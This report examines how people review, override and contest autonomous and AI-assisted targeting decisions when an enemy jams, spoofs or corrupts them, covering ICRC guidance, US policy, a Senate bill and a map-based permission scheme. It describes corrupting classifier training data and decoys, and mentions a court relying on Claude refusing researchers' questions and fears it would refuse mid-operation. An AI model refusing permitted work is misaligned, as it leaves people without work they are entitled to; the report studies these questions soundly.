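# Human review and correction of autonomous targeting decisions when an adversary interferes

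## How a targeting decision is made, and where a person can step in

Armed forces use software to find targets, choose among them and, in some weapons, attack them. People can review a proposed or pending attack before it takes effect, or override the system with an order that stops or changes an attack it would otherwise carry out. After a strike, they can contest the decision through an investigation, a complaint, a claim for compensation or a prosecution. All of this is harder in a contested environment, where an adversary actively disrupts communications, navigation, sensors, software or operators. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to discuss how large the human role must be.

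### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio emissions, and the weapon strikes whatever matches a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of one type of vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not choose the specific object it will hit, and probably will not know when or where it will strike. For example, Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that combines features of a missile and a drone, circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions,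 then dives into the source. Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence; the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

A weapon can be autonomous even if a person can stop it. The US Department of Defense definition, quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), expressly includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. The Geneva meetings arrived at similar wording for lethal systems in 2026.

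A targeting decision-support system, by contrast, proposes or ranks targets for people to approve but does not fire. Gospel, which the Israeli military uses, is an example. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes it as software that processes drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action before the coordinates go to a weapon.

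Both kinds of system are well established. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), 49 of these could select and attack targets without human intervention, while another 50 used automatic recognition only to help an operator decide. The two groups differ in whether a person must approve the attack, but this difference matters little if the person accepts the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

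### One attack from start to finish

Suppose an army wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar with a one-way attack drone, which flies into its target and explodes. Targeting begins well before launch. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach a six-phase cycle: the commander states objectives; staff develop and prioritise targets; staff analyse which capabilities would suit those targets; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and staff assess the result. The early phases set which types of object the force may attack, what it must leave alone, and who may approve a strike. A person can review and change everything at this stage, and usually has more time to do so than at any later stage.

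For mobile targets, which turn up at short notice, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) divide the execution of an attack into find, fix, track, target and engage steps. The find step is detection, for example when a sensor picks up radar emissions or software marks a shape in drone footage. An analyst can look at the raw data and reject the detection. The fix step covers locating the object and identifying it, including whether it is a radar, whether it belongs to the enemy and whether it is real. Italy attached a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), holding that forces obtain positive identification in the fix step when they engage a target dynamically. A mistake missed in this step is hard to catch later, because the staff who choose the weapon and the moment tend to take the object's identity as given.

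The next step is selection. Staff weigh the radar against other targets, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Decision-support software may have ranked the options, and a person can reorder the list or remove the radar from it. An officer then approves or refuses the attack. Nothing happens up to this point unless somebody acts, but after launch the attack goes ahead unless somebody orders it to stop and the order reaches the moving weapon.

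During the flight, the operator watches the drone's video and can steer it away. Over the last stretch, terminal guidance may take over, with onboard software steering the drone to the object the operator has marked. The operator can still check the video and cancel if the designers kept that option and the link holds, but the link may fail close to the ground and near an enemy jammer. After impact, the operator can no longer intervene. Staff then establish what the drone hit, correct the target list, hold back a second strike if the first was a mistake, and pass suspected violations to investigators. These steps can prevent further mistaken strikes.

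A Harpy doing the same job follows the same steps, but launch comes near the beginning instead of near the end. People set the target type, the area and the period, and then launch the weapon. The weapon then detects, identifies and selects targets itself, and nobody approves the particular strike. The ICRC concludes that commanders must therefore assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

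It matters a great deal which step the software takes over, and the last chance to stop an attack shifts with that choice. Lundgren and Wood regard software that tracks a target a person has already identified as far less troubling than software that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person.

| Arrangement | Who or what selects the particular target | Last chance to stop |
|---|---|---|
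| Attack drone with a working link | The operator | Shortly before impact, if the design allows a late abort |
| Attack drone that loses its link after the operator has marked a target | The operator | Just before the link fails |
| Air-defence system under human supervision | Software | Between the software's selection and firing |
| Loitering munition with no link to an operator | Software | Launch |

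*The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), a report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says most participants in the Geneva debate agree that human control has to mean more than being able to abort at the final moment. The earlier steps also matter, and some people think they matter more.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role refer to the loop of sensing, processing and acting that engineers use to describe an autonomous system. A person is in the loop if each attack needs that person's approval, and on the loop if he or she supervises and can stop an attack. A person who can neither approve nor stop an attack once the weapon is on its way is out of the loop. Most autonomous weapons in service, with the large exception of mines, have a person on the loop. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises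 almost all of them in real time, and that close-in guns and similar systems that shoot down incoming missiles let the user cancel or suspend an attack.

All of these labels can apply to a single weapon at different moments in one flight. Wood and colleagues describe drones with "last mile" autonomy, software that completes the attack if electronic warfare cuts the connection; the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones offers such a module. The operator of such a drone starts in the loop by approving the target, and is on the loop while watching the software steer. If the enemy then chooses to jam the link and breaks it, the operator is out of the loop.

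Commanders can also cause such a change deliberately by altering the weapon's permission state, which is the set of actions its software may take at a given moment without new human input. Lundgren and Wood give the example of missile-armed drones that find enemy positions during a reconnaissance flight. The drones' overseers then switch them to a mode that also allows strikes.

An operator can lose the ability to intervene even when the weapon is not autonomous. Suppose a drone loses its link while homing in on a truck its operator marked. The operator can no longer call it back, just as a gunner cannot call back a shell, but the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous for having "locked on" to a pre-defined target alone. If the truck drives off and the software chooses another vehicle, the software has selected a target, which is what the definition covers. A rule limited to autonomous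 weapons would therefore apply only in the second case, although the operator cannot stop the drone in either.

### What a person needs in order to stop an attack

In June 2018 the ICRC brought together specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence to work out what human control requires in technical terms. Drawing on that meeting, it listed three conditions for effective supervision: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means to intervene. These conditions are a test for any claim that a person controls a weapon.

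*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) sets out the standard account of awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands what they mean and predicts what will happen next. The drone operator, for example, might see a bus beside the radar truck, understand that it carries civilians, and foresee that it will still be there when the drone arrives. An operator who only sees the bus has no reason to abort, even if the video is clear.

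The time available to step in runs from when the operator realises that something is wrong to when no order can help. It can be very short. The ICRC notes that supervised air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. One remedy it suggests is a built-in delay, so that the system always alerts the operator and leaves enough time for a decision before it attacks. This is plausible for a weapon that searches for parked vehicles, but there may be no time for a delay against an incoming missile.

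To intervene, a person needs a permanent communication link to a remote weapon, or physical controls for one within reach. They also need an interface of screens and switches, which, according to Puscas, operators use to monitor a system, deactivate it or take over manually. A stop button alone may not be enough, because an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air and the ICRC warns that a sudden interruption can be more dangerous than waiting. Someone has to decide beforehand what a drone does after the order to abort.

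Human supervision works only if the operator has a clear view, a working link and enough time to act, so an adversary can defeat it by removing any one of the three. An operator with only half a second to act cannot control the weapon, however good the view and link. Even when all three conditions are met, the ICRC calls supervision "not a panacea", partly because of automation bias and partly because operators may shift moral responsibility onto the machine. An officer who reviews a target proposed by software before launch also needs to understand the target, have time to check it, and have the power to refuse.

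Much of the experience behind the list comes from civilian robots, such as self-driving cars and industrial machines, which rarely have to work against a determined opponent. War is different. The ICRC holds that hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. The main forms of interference bear on the three conditions as follows:

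- Jamming drowns out a signal. On the control link it takes away the means to intervene, on the video link it takes away awareness, and because many jammers cover a whole area, as Lundgren and Wood point out, a drone can lose contact to one that nobody aimed at it.
- Spoofing replaces a signal with a false one. A drone that receives false navigation signals may report a position where it is not, and the operator then judges the attack against the wrong piece of ground.
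- Decoys imitate the shape, heat or emissions of a real target. They can mislead the software and the reviewer alike, and in large numbers they use up the reviewer's time.
- Corrupted data are false or altered records in the databases from which software proposes targets, or in the material from which it learned to recognise them. A reviewer who checks a proposal against the same records will find that everything agrees.
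- Intrusion means breaking into the software or the network. An intruder can alter what the operator sees, delay an order or disable the stop function.
- Attacks on operators range from false alarms that distract a crew to a strike on the control station, which can remove awareness, time and means at once.

An operator usually notices jamming, because the picture breaks up or the weapon stops responding. Spoofing, good decoys and corrupted data can be harder to notice because they leave a scene that looks normal. The operator then has no reason to use the stop button, even if it works.

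There are three competing views on where in the targeting process human judgement is required when an adversary interferes. The first is that a person must decide on each strike. Asaro, in a statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, asked that a commander have full awareness of the target area "for each and every attack". The second is that people should exercise that judgement before launch. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, does not require the weapon itself to tell combatants from civilians, and that people must decide in which circumstances a system may operate. The third, held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is that states should ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and autonomous weapons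 that target human beings, and should restrict other autonomous weapons by target, place, duration and a requirement for timely human intervention. The three sides disagree about whether a stop order can arrive in time, what a weapon should do when it loses contact, whether reviewers catch the machine's errors, what the law already requires before and after a strike, and whether the ability to stop a weapon should become a binding rule.

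## The view that a person must decide on each strike

People who want a human decision before every lethal attack, or at least a working veto, base their case on how modern targeting software fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, made that case to Congress in an April 2026 paper. ARI sees military value in autonomous weapons, but objects to combining them with machine learning and moving them from air defence into ground combat and cities without a person who can stop a mistake.

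### Why the software needs a person to check it

Engineers wrote the rules for older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot, so after an accident they can trace which rule produced the result. A learned classifier derives its rules from examples. It does well on scenes that resemble those examples but can do badly on others, and it may be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. ARI gives the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone footage. Its developers had trained the image software mainly on data from Afghanistan. When US staff tried to use it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was not useful, and the programme had to collect satellite images of Ukraine to train it further.

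In peacetime such failures might be rare accidents, but an enemy can cause them on purpose. It can corrupt the training data so that the classifier consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. It can also alter the object being classified. Researchers have made image software classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking pieces of tape to it. ARI expects a capable intelligence service to study a targeting system, discover where it fails and then create those conditions. An error rate measured on a test range is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate in a war.

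Supporters call the human reviewer the last independent check because a person looking at the taped sign still sees a stop sign. If software wrongly marks one vehicle in a hundred as a target, and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of these errors, only one vehicle in a thousand is wrongly attacked. But the benefit disappears if the same decoy fools the reviewer, or if the reviewer sees little more than the software's label.

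ARI treats operators as the last safeguard, but it also says they cannot reliably spot a classifier's failures as they happen. Both claims can hold only if operators have an independent view of the target and enough time to use it.

Having a person decide on each strike need not slow an attack much. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by ARI, points out that homing missiles and torpedoes already steer themselves after launch, so the human only has to authorise the target. The hardest case is a jammed battlefield, where a drone that must wait for approval may be useless. ARI calls this the strongest argument for autonomy, but adds that nobody can call off a mistaken attack when communications are jammed. Supporters of judgement before launch claim that jamming has made approval of each strike unworkable.

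### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also Anthropic's main reason for refusing to let the US Department of Defense use its AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes documents from both sides. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

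Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote in January 2026 that the company based its proposals on "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the department's conduct of operations. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do". He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons therefore concerned present reliability, and the company could still change its position.

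The Pentagon answered that the law and the chain of command set the limits on military force, and that a supplier should not add its own. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. In a memorandum on 2 March, Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a battle, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a restriction.

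If Michael's account of the meeting is right, the department had a serious point, because a unit in combat may have no time to call a supplier. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. It also treated as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The restriction was a promise in a contract that the company had no technical means to enforce. ARI wants a different kind of veto, one that lets an operator stop a particular strike, whereas Anthropic's restriction would have let a supplier rule out a category of use.

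Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. That day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both designations. One law concerns what an "adversary" may do to a national security system, while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers what "any person" may do, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The difference in wording did much to decide the cases:

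- On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic under the "adversary" law. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising the government, and that they had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model.
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under the "any person" law, by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives, and held that the law requires no hostile intent. The dissenting judge would have required it.

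The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had given little weight to what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

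Both sides have supporters whose concerns extend beyond this one company. The America First Policy Institute holds that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its decision would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

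Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The petition was still pending two days later, and Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) described a rehearing as likely. A permanent injunction blocks the designation that Lin struck down, but under the other designation the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

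The rulings are based on retaliation and procurement law and do not settle whether software is reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. They do show that a supplier's contract is a weak way to keep a person in the decision, because the Pentagon can refuse the term and exclude the company that insists on it. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

### The five-second minimum

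ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. It says that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about seven seconds. Five seconds is therefore near the bottom of the range in which ARI thinks judgement is possible. ARI chose a low figure so that the rule could apply to fast engagements.

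ARI cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian defence report on telling friend from foe for these numbers. The driving evidence may be too optimistic for targeting. A driver who looks up at a road already knows what other cars are likely doing, while a reviewer may have to work out whether a truck belongs to the enemy, who is in it and whether the picture is genuine.

The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the five seconds run out. ARI says the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the norm, and defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that stops and waits for approval. Elsewhere it says the window preserves "some possibility of intervention", which sounds more like a veto. If the operator is distracted or the link fails, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, but one subject only to a veto attacks. An enemy who can jam the link would therefore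 prevent the strike under an approval rule, and prevent the operator from correcting it under a veto rule, so Congress would have to specify which rule it meant.

An operational commander could waive the window when the mission made this necessary, but Congress would have to be notified, as it already is about covert action and cyber operations. The proposed law would also exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, such as a gun firing at an incoming missile. ARI argues that, even with these exceptions, the law would require anyone who wanted to remove the human check to give a reason, whereas the current argument is over whether to add one.

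The other half of the proposal would require suppliers to show that a system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before they could win a Pentagon contract. A document called a model card would record the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures, and the missions it should not be used for. In the Maven case, staff could have learned in advance from such a card that the software had been trained mainly on data from Afghanistan. ARI puts this check early because choices about data and testing largely determine whether an operator can later supervise the weapon. However, the card can list only known failures, and an adversary will be looking for others.

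### Is five seconds enough, and does the waiver swallow the rule?

ARI's own paper contains some of the best evidence that the five-second figure is too short. When a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. ARI concludes that with ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless because the operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it.

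ARI replies that the window is a minimum and does not guarantee good judgement. Operators also need training, screens that show why the software recommends a target, and commanders who expect them to question it, but none of this helps someone who has no time. This is a fair defence of having some minimum, but a weaker defence of five seconds, since a unit could obey the law while its operators approved everything they saw. Experiments on reviewers give some idea of how often people do this.

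An enemy could make the problem worse by sending many decoys at once. Suppose twelve proposed targets appear together and the law sets a separate five-second review window for each. All twelve windows close after five seconds, but one reviewer would need a minute to give each target five seconds of attention. The rule would work better if it limited how many proposals a reviewer receives at a time, or set longer windows for targets that are unlikely to move soon, such as a parked radar truck.

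Another objection is that commanders will most want to use the waiver when the fighting is fast or the enemy is jamming their links, which is also when ARI expects the software to fail and supervision to break down. Proponents reply that a waiver at least makes removing the person a deliberate choice, and one that is reported to Congress. Notification could expose a commander who routinely waives the rule, but it would not by itself stop a mistaken strike.

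The exclusion for urgent defence may be the larger gap. Patriot, an air and missile defence system, sometimes has only seconds to act, so the exclusion could cover the weapon whose accidents ARI uses to show that supervision fails. The proposal is stronger for attack drones and loitering munitions used against vehicles, because a short delay rarely defeats the purpose of those attacks.

### Senate bill S.4697

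Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services, which is the last step shown in the official text. The bill covers autonomous weapons, and also semi-autonomous ones that attack only what a person has selected, if they use artificial intelligence to propose, rank or attack targets. Its main requirements are these:

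- A commander must be accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements" and exercise ultimate judgement and control over the use of force.
- The weapon must keep to a set time, area and group of targets, and end the attack if it cannot. Widening these limits requires a commander's review.
- Operators must have clear procedures to stop and disable the weapon, and timely information about the quality of the data it is using.
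- The system must keep records of target selection and operators' actions in enough detail for a later investigation.
- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and testing must include realistic enemy interference.

The Pentagon would also have to review the systems it already uses and stop using any that it could not certify as compliant.

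The Senate bill sets no minimum decision time. It provides only that testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. It also does not clearly require a separate human decision on each strike, because a commander can be responsible for a whole class of engagements. The bill exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, which could leave out some decision-support software.

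However, the Senate bill treats urgent defence more strictly than ARI's outline does. Its exemption applies only if there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot and if death or serious injury to any person is not reasonably foreseeable. A system used only against incoming missiles could qualify, but Patriot probably could not when it might fire at a crewed aircraft. The exemption also lists "unmanned aircraft systems" separately. The drafters presumably meant defence against enemy drones, but the wording could also cover drones that carry out attacks.

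The bill's clearest rule covers interference with the communications link. If an unmanned weapon's link fails or degrades, the weapon must not select and attack anything that an authorised operator has not already selected. A drone could finish its attack on a truck the operator had selected, but could not switch to another vehicle. The operator may select a particular formation of tanks in advance, but not every tank of a given model that the weapon finds. A Harpy would probably break this rule because it is launched against a type of radar.

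## The view that judgement should be exercised before launch

The people who launch a Harpy make all their decisions before launch. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues that human judgement should be exercised at this stage in any war where the enemy can cut the link to a weapon. His argument appears in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

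### Why approval of each strike is fragile

Approving each strike requires a working link, time and attention, and Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement nearly suicidal. Jamming inside this belt routinely cuts the link, and terminal guidance then completes the attack. The operator's role often ends when the software locks on, hundreds of metres before impact. Where the link survives, operators report more engagements than they can properly review.

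Carey concludes that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because an officer who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is only signing off on the machine's choice. This goes too far, since a hurried operator who approves almost everything may still cancel when a school bus appears on the screen. But the enemy decides when to jam, so an army that relies mainly on approval lets the enemy disable its main safeguard.

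The enemy cannot jam a decision that a commander made before launch, and staff who plan an attack may have hours instead of seconds to check where the hospitals are, consult a lawyer and record their reasons. Carey wants legal and ethical responsibility to attach to these decisions because commanders make them at human speed and with adequate information. He accepts that people can still approve individual strikes in quieter areas, or with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam.

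### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy leaves room for this approach. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The United States has deliberately left "appropriate" open. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain why in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026): the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and even the particular function within a weapon. A system defending against drones under heavy attack, for example, may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition over a city. A commander's choice of target type, area and time could therefore count as appropriate judgement, even if nobody approves the strike itself.

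*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, aims to correct the common misunderstanding that the Pentagon's 2012 directive banned autonomous weapons or required a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 version of the directive kept the flexible standard. Mako and Al-Thani say that operators must in practice be able to understand the system, intervene and override it when necessary. The summary of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a narrower duty, which is that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. It is hard to see how a weapon that nobody can contact after launch could meet either requirement.

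An organisation that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption, such as the one the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive gave to cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not change the approval requirements. A working group assembles the file, and senior officials decide before development, and again before fielding, whether the system meets the directive's requirements. They approve a type of weapon rather than a mission, so the commander who uses it still has to choose the place and time. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA.

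The directive also treats enemy interference as something to plan for. The 2012 text, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures among the causes of failure. These failures can lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. If a false signal draws a weapon onto a civilian truck, the Pentagon cannot dismiss the strike as bad luck, because its own policy directs designers and testers to make such engagements less likely.

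### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for "controllable" systems, which it defines by the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text is probably still in force, though the Pentagon could have updated it without an announcement.

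The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also includes a warning against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, that is current practice, which the Pentagon could change without breaking the directive.

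The number of weapons under the directive is likely to grow. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after Trump's order, proposes that the new definition also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would matter a great deal if human judgement moved to the planning stage, because planners would often rely on such software to choose targets and areas, and a review of the drone alone would miss the software's errors.

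### Carey's programs and map cells

Carey proposes that commanders set a program and a map before launch. The program covers every instruction the weapon is given before the moment of attack: the classes of target it may attack, the rules it applies and how much autonomy it has. The map divides the operating area into cells, and for each cell the commander sets a risk level, a matching limit on autonomy and a time when the permission expires. Testers give each type of drone a certified rating based on their confidence that it can carry out a given program.

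A drone could then attack without further approval only if four conditions held:

- It is in a cell that allows autonomous attacks.
- The time window for that cell is open.
- The object belongs to a class of target that the program permits.
- The drone's rating is high enough for the cell.

Suppose a drone takes off at 14:00 to hunt armoured vehicles, and its route crosses a village, a friendly platoon's position and a stretch of open ground. Staff have marked the village as high risk, and the drone's rating is too low for it to choose targets there. It may attack only under direct human control, so if jamming cuts the link it flies on without attacking. Staff have set the same limit over the platoon. They have found no civilians or friendly troops on the open ground and have allowed the drone to find and strike armoured vehicles there autonomously from 14:10 to 14:40. At 14:40 it switches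 to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new permission.

With one setting for the whole flight, the commander would have to choose between a drone that is too dangerous over the village and one that is nearly useless over the open ground. The commander could change the setting by radio, but only while the link worked. With Carey's map, the drone's permissions change when it crosses a line on the map or when its clock reaches a set time.

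Carey would let a system with a high enough rating make its own targeting decisions even in a cell that contains a hospital, so the map does not guarantee that a person will approve attacks near civilians. The patients' protection then depends on how well the testers evaluated the system.

Armies already use maps in a similar way. Staff activate and deactivate kill boxes (areas where forces may attack) by time, and mark other areas as no-fire zones. This experience suggests that commanders could learn to manage cells. But Carey reports no trial of the full scheme, and kill boxes have mostly been used with weapons whose crews could still look at the target.

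He also expects the scheme to make responsibility easier to trace. After a mistaken strike, investigators could ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly, whether the drone deserved its rating and whether the military need justified the permission. This would be an improvement on having only a record of an operator's click. But if the cell was empty when staff checked it and the testers did their job honestly, investigators would know exactly how the deaths happened and might still find nobody at fault.

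### Why a stored boundary survives jamming

The drone carries its map as a set of coordinates. It compares them with its estimated position and an onboard clock, so it needs no message from the operator. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the drone can switch to inertial navigation. Its sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and its software adds up these measurements to work out how far the drone has moved. Small errors also add up, so the estimated position drifts from the true one until the drone gets a position fix from an outside source.

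Suppose the position estimate is wrong by at most 10 metres when jamming starts, and the possible error grows by 20 metres a minute. After *t* minutes the error could be as much as 10 + 20*t* metres, or 310 metres after 15 minutes. If the village lies 200 metres from the edge of the open ground, the drone could be over the village while its software places it in the cell where it may attack. Real drift is less regular and can speed up during the flight.

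Carey replies that engineers can measure drift and allow for it. Certifiers would refuse to let a drone operate autonomously in any cell where its position might be too uncertain. In practice, staff would need a buffer inside the edge of each cell at least as wide as the largest likely error. That is easy in a desert, but in a built-up area a buffer of 310 metres on each side would cover the whole of a cell 500 metres across.

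Spoofing is a harder problem because the drone may accept false satellite signals and treat its position as accurate. A buffer calculated from normal drift would not cover the error. Designers could have the drone ignore satellite signals from take-off, but it would then drift for the whole flight.

The software would also have to check the target's position. A drone over the open ground may detect a vehicle in the village, and it should not be allowed to attack that vehicle just because the drone itself is on the permitted side of the line.

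### Aegis warships and meaningful human command

Carey uses the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system as a precedent for choosing a program. The commander of an Aegis warship selects among doctrines, which combine different levels of autonomy for different expected threats. The system then operates within the selected doctrine, and the commander does not approve every interception.

This shows that commanders can decide in advance how much autonomy a weapon will have, but they work in easier conditions than the operators of attack drones. As Carey points out, a warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has a large crew for each machine. A swarm of fast attack drones may need a different program from one street to the next. An Aegis commander is also on board, and can switch doctrines without a radio link that an enemy could jam. Even in these easier conditions, the crew of the Aegis cruiser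 USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) offers a looser model based on mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. A commander would delegate authority to a machine in a similar way, within set limits, and rely on training, certification and the rules of the unit as a whole. The established idea of meaningful human control requires that a person can understand a system, intervene and override it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this requirement depends too heavily on a continuous link and gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful.

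Their example is a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander approves when the news arrives partway through.

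Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. The same freedom would be much more dangerous in a weapon. A drone might attack a vehicle just outside its permitted area because the commander had wanted the enemy column stopped, and a commander who disagreed could not undo the strike. Under Carey's scheme, by contrast, a drone that reaches a limit becomes more restricted. Neither proposal adequately answers what a weapon should do by default when it loses contact.

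Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, meant something closer to Carey's fixed limits. According to Hepworth and colleagues, Devitt took the idea from advance directives, in which patients state what care they would accept. A commander would likewise specify in advance what a weapon may do in a range of situations.

### Civilians move after staff draw the map

At 14:00 the open ground is empty. At 14:20 a group of families leaves the village and starts to cross the open ground, but the drone is already in the cell and has permission to attack until 14:40. If the enemy has cut the link, nobody can change the map.

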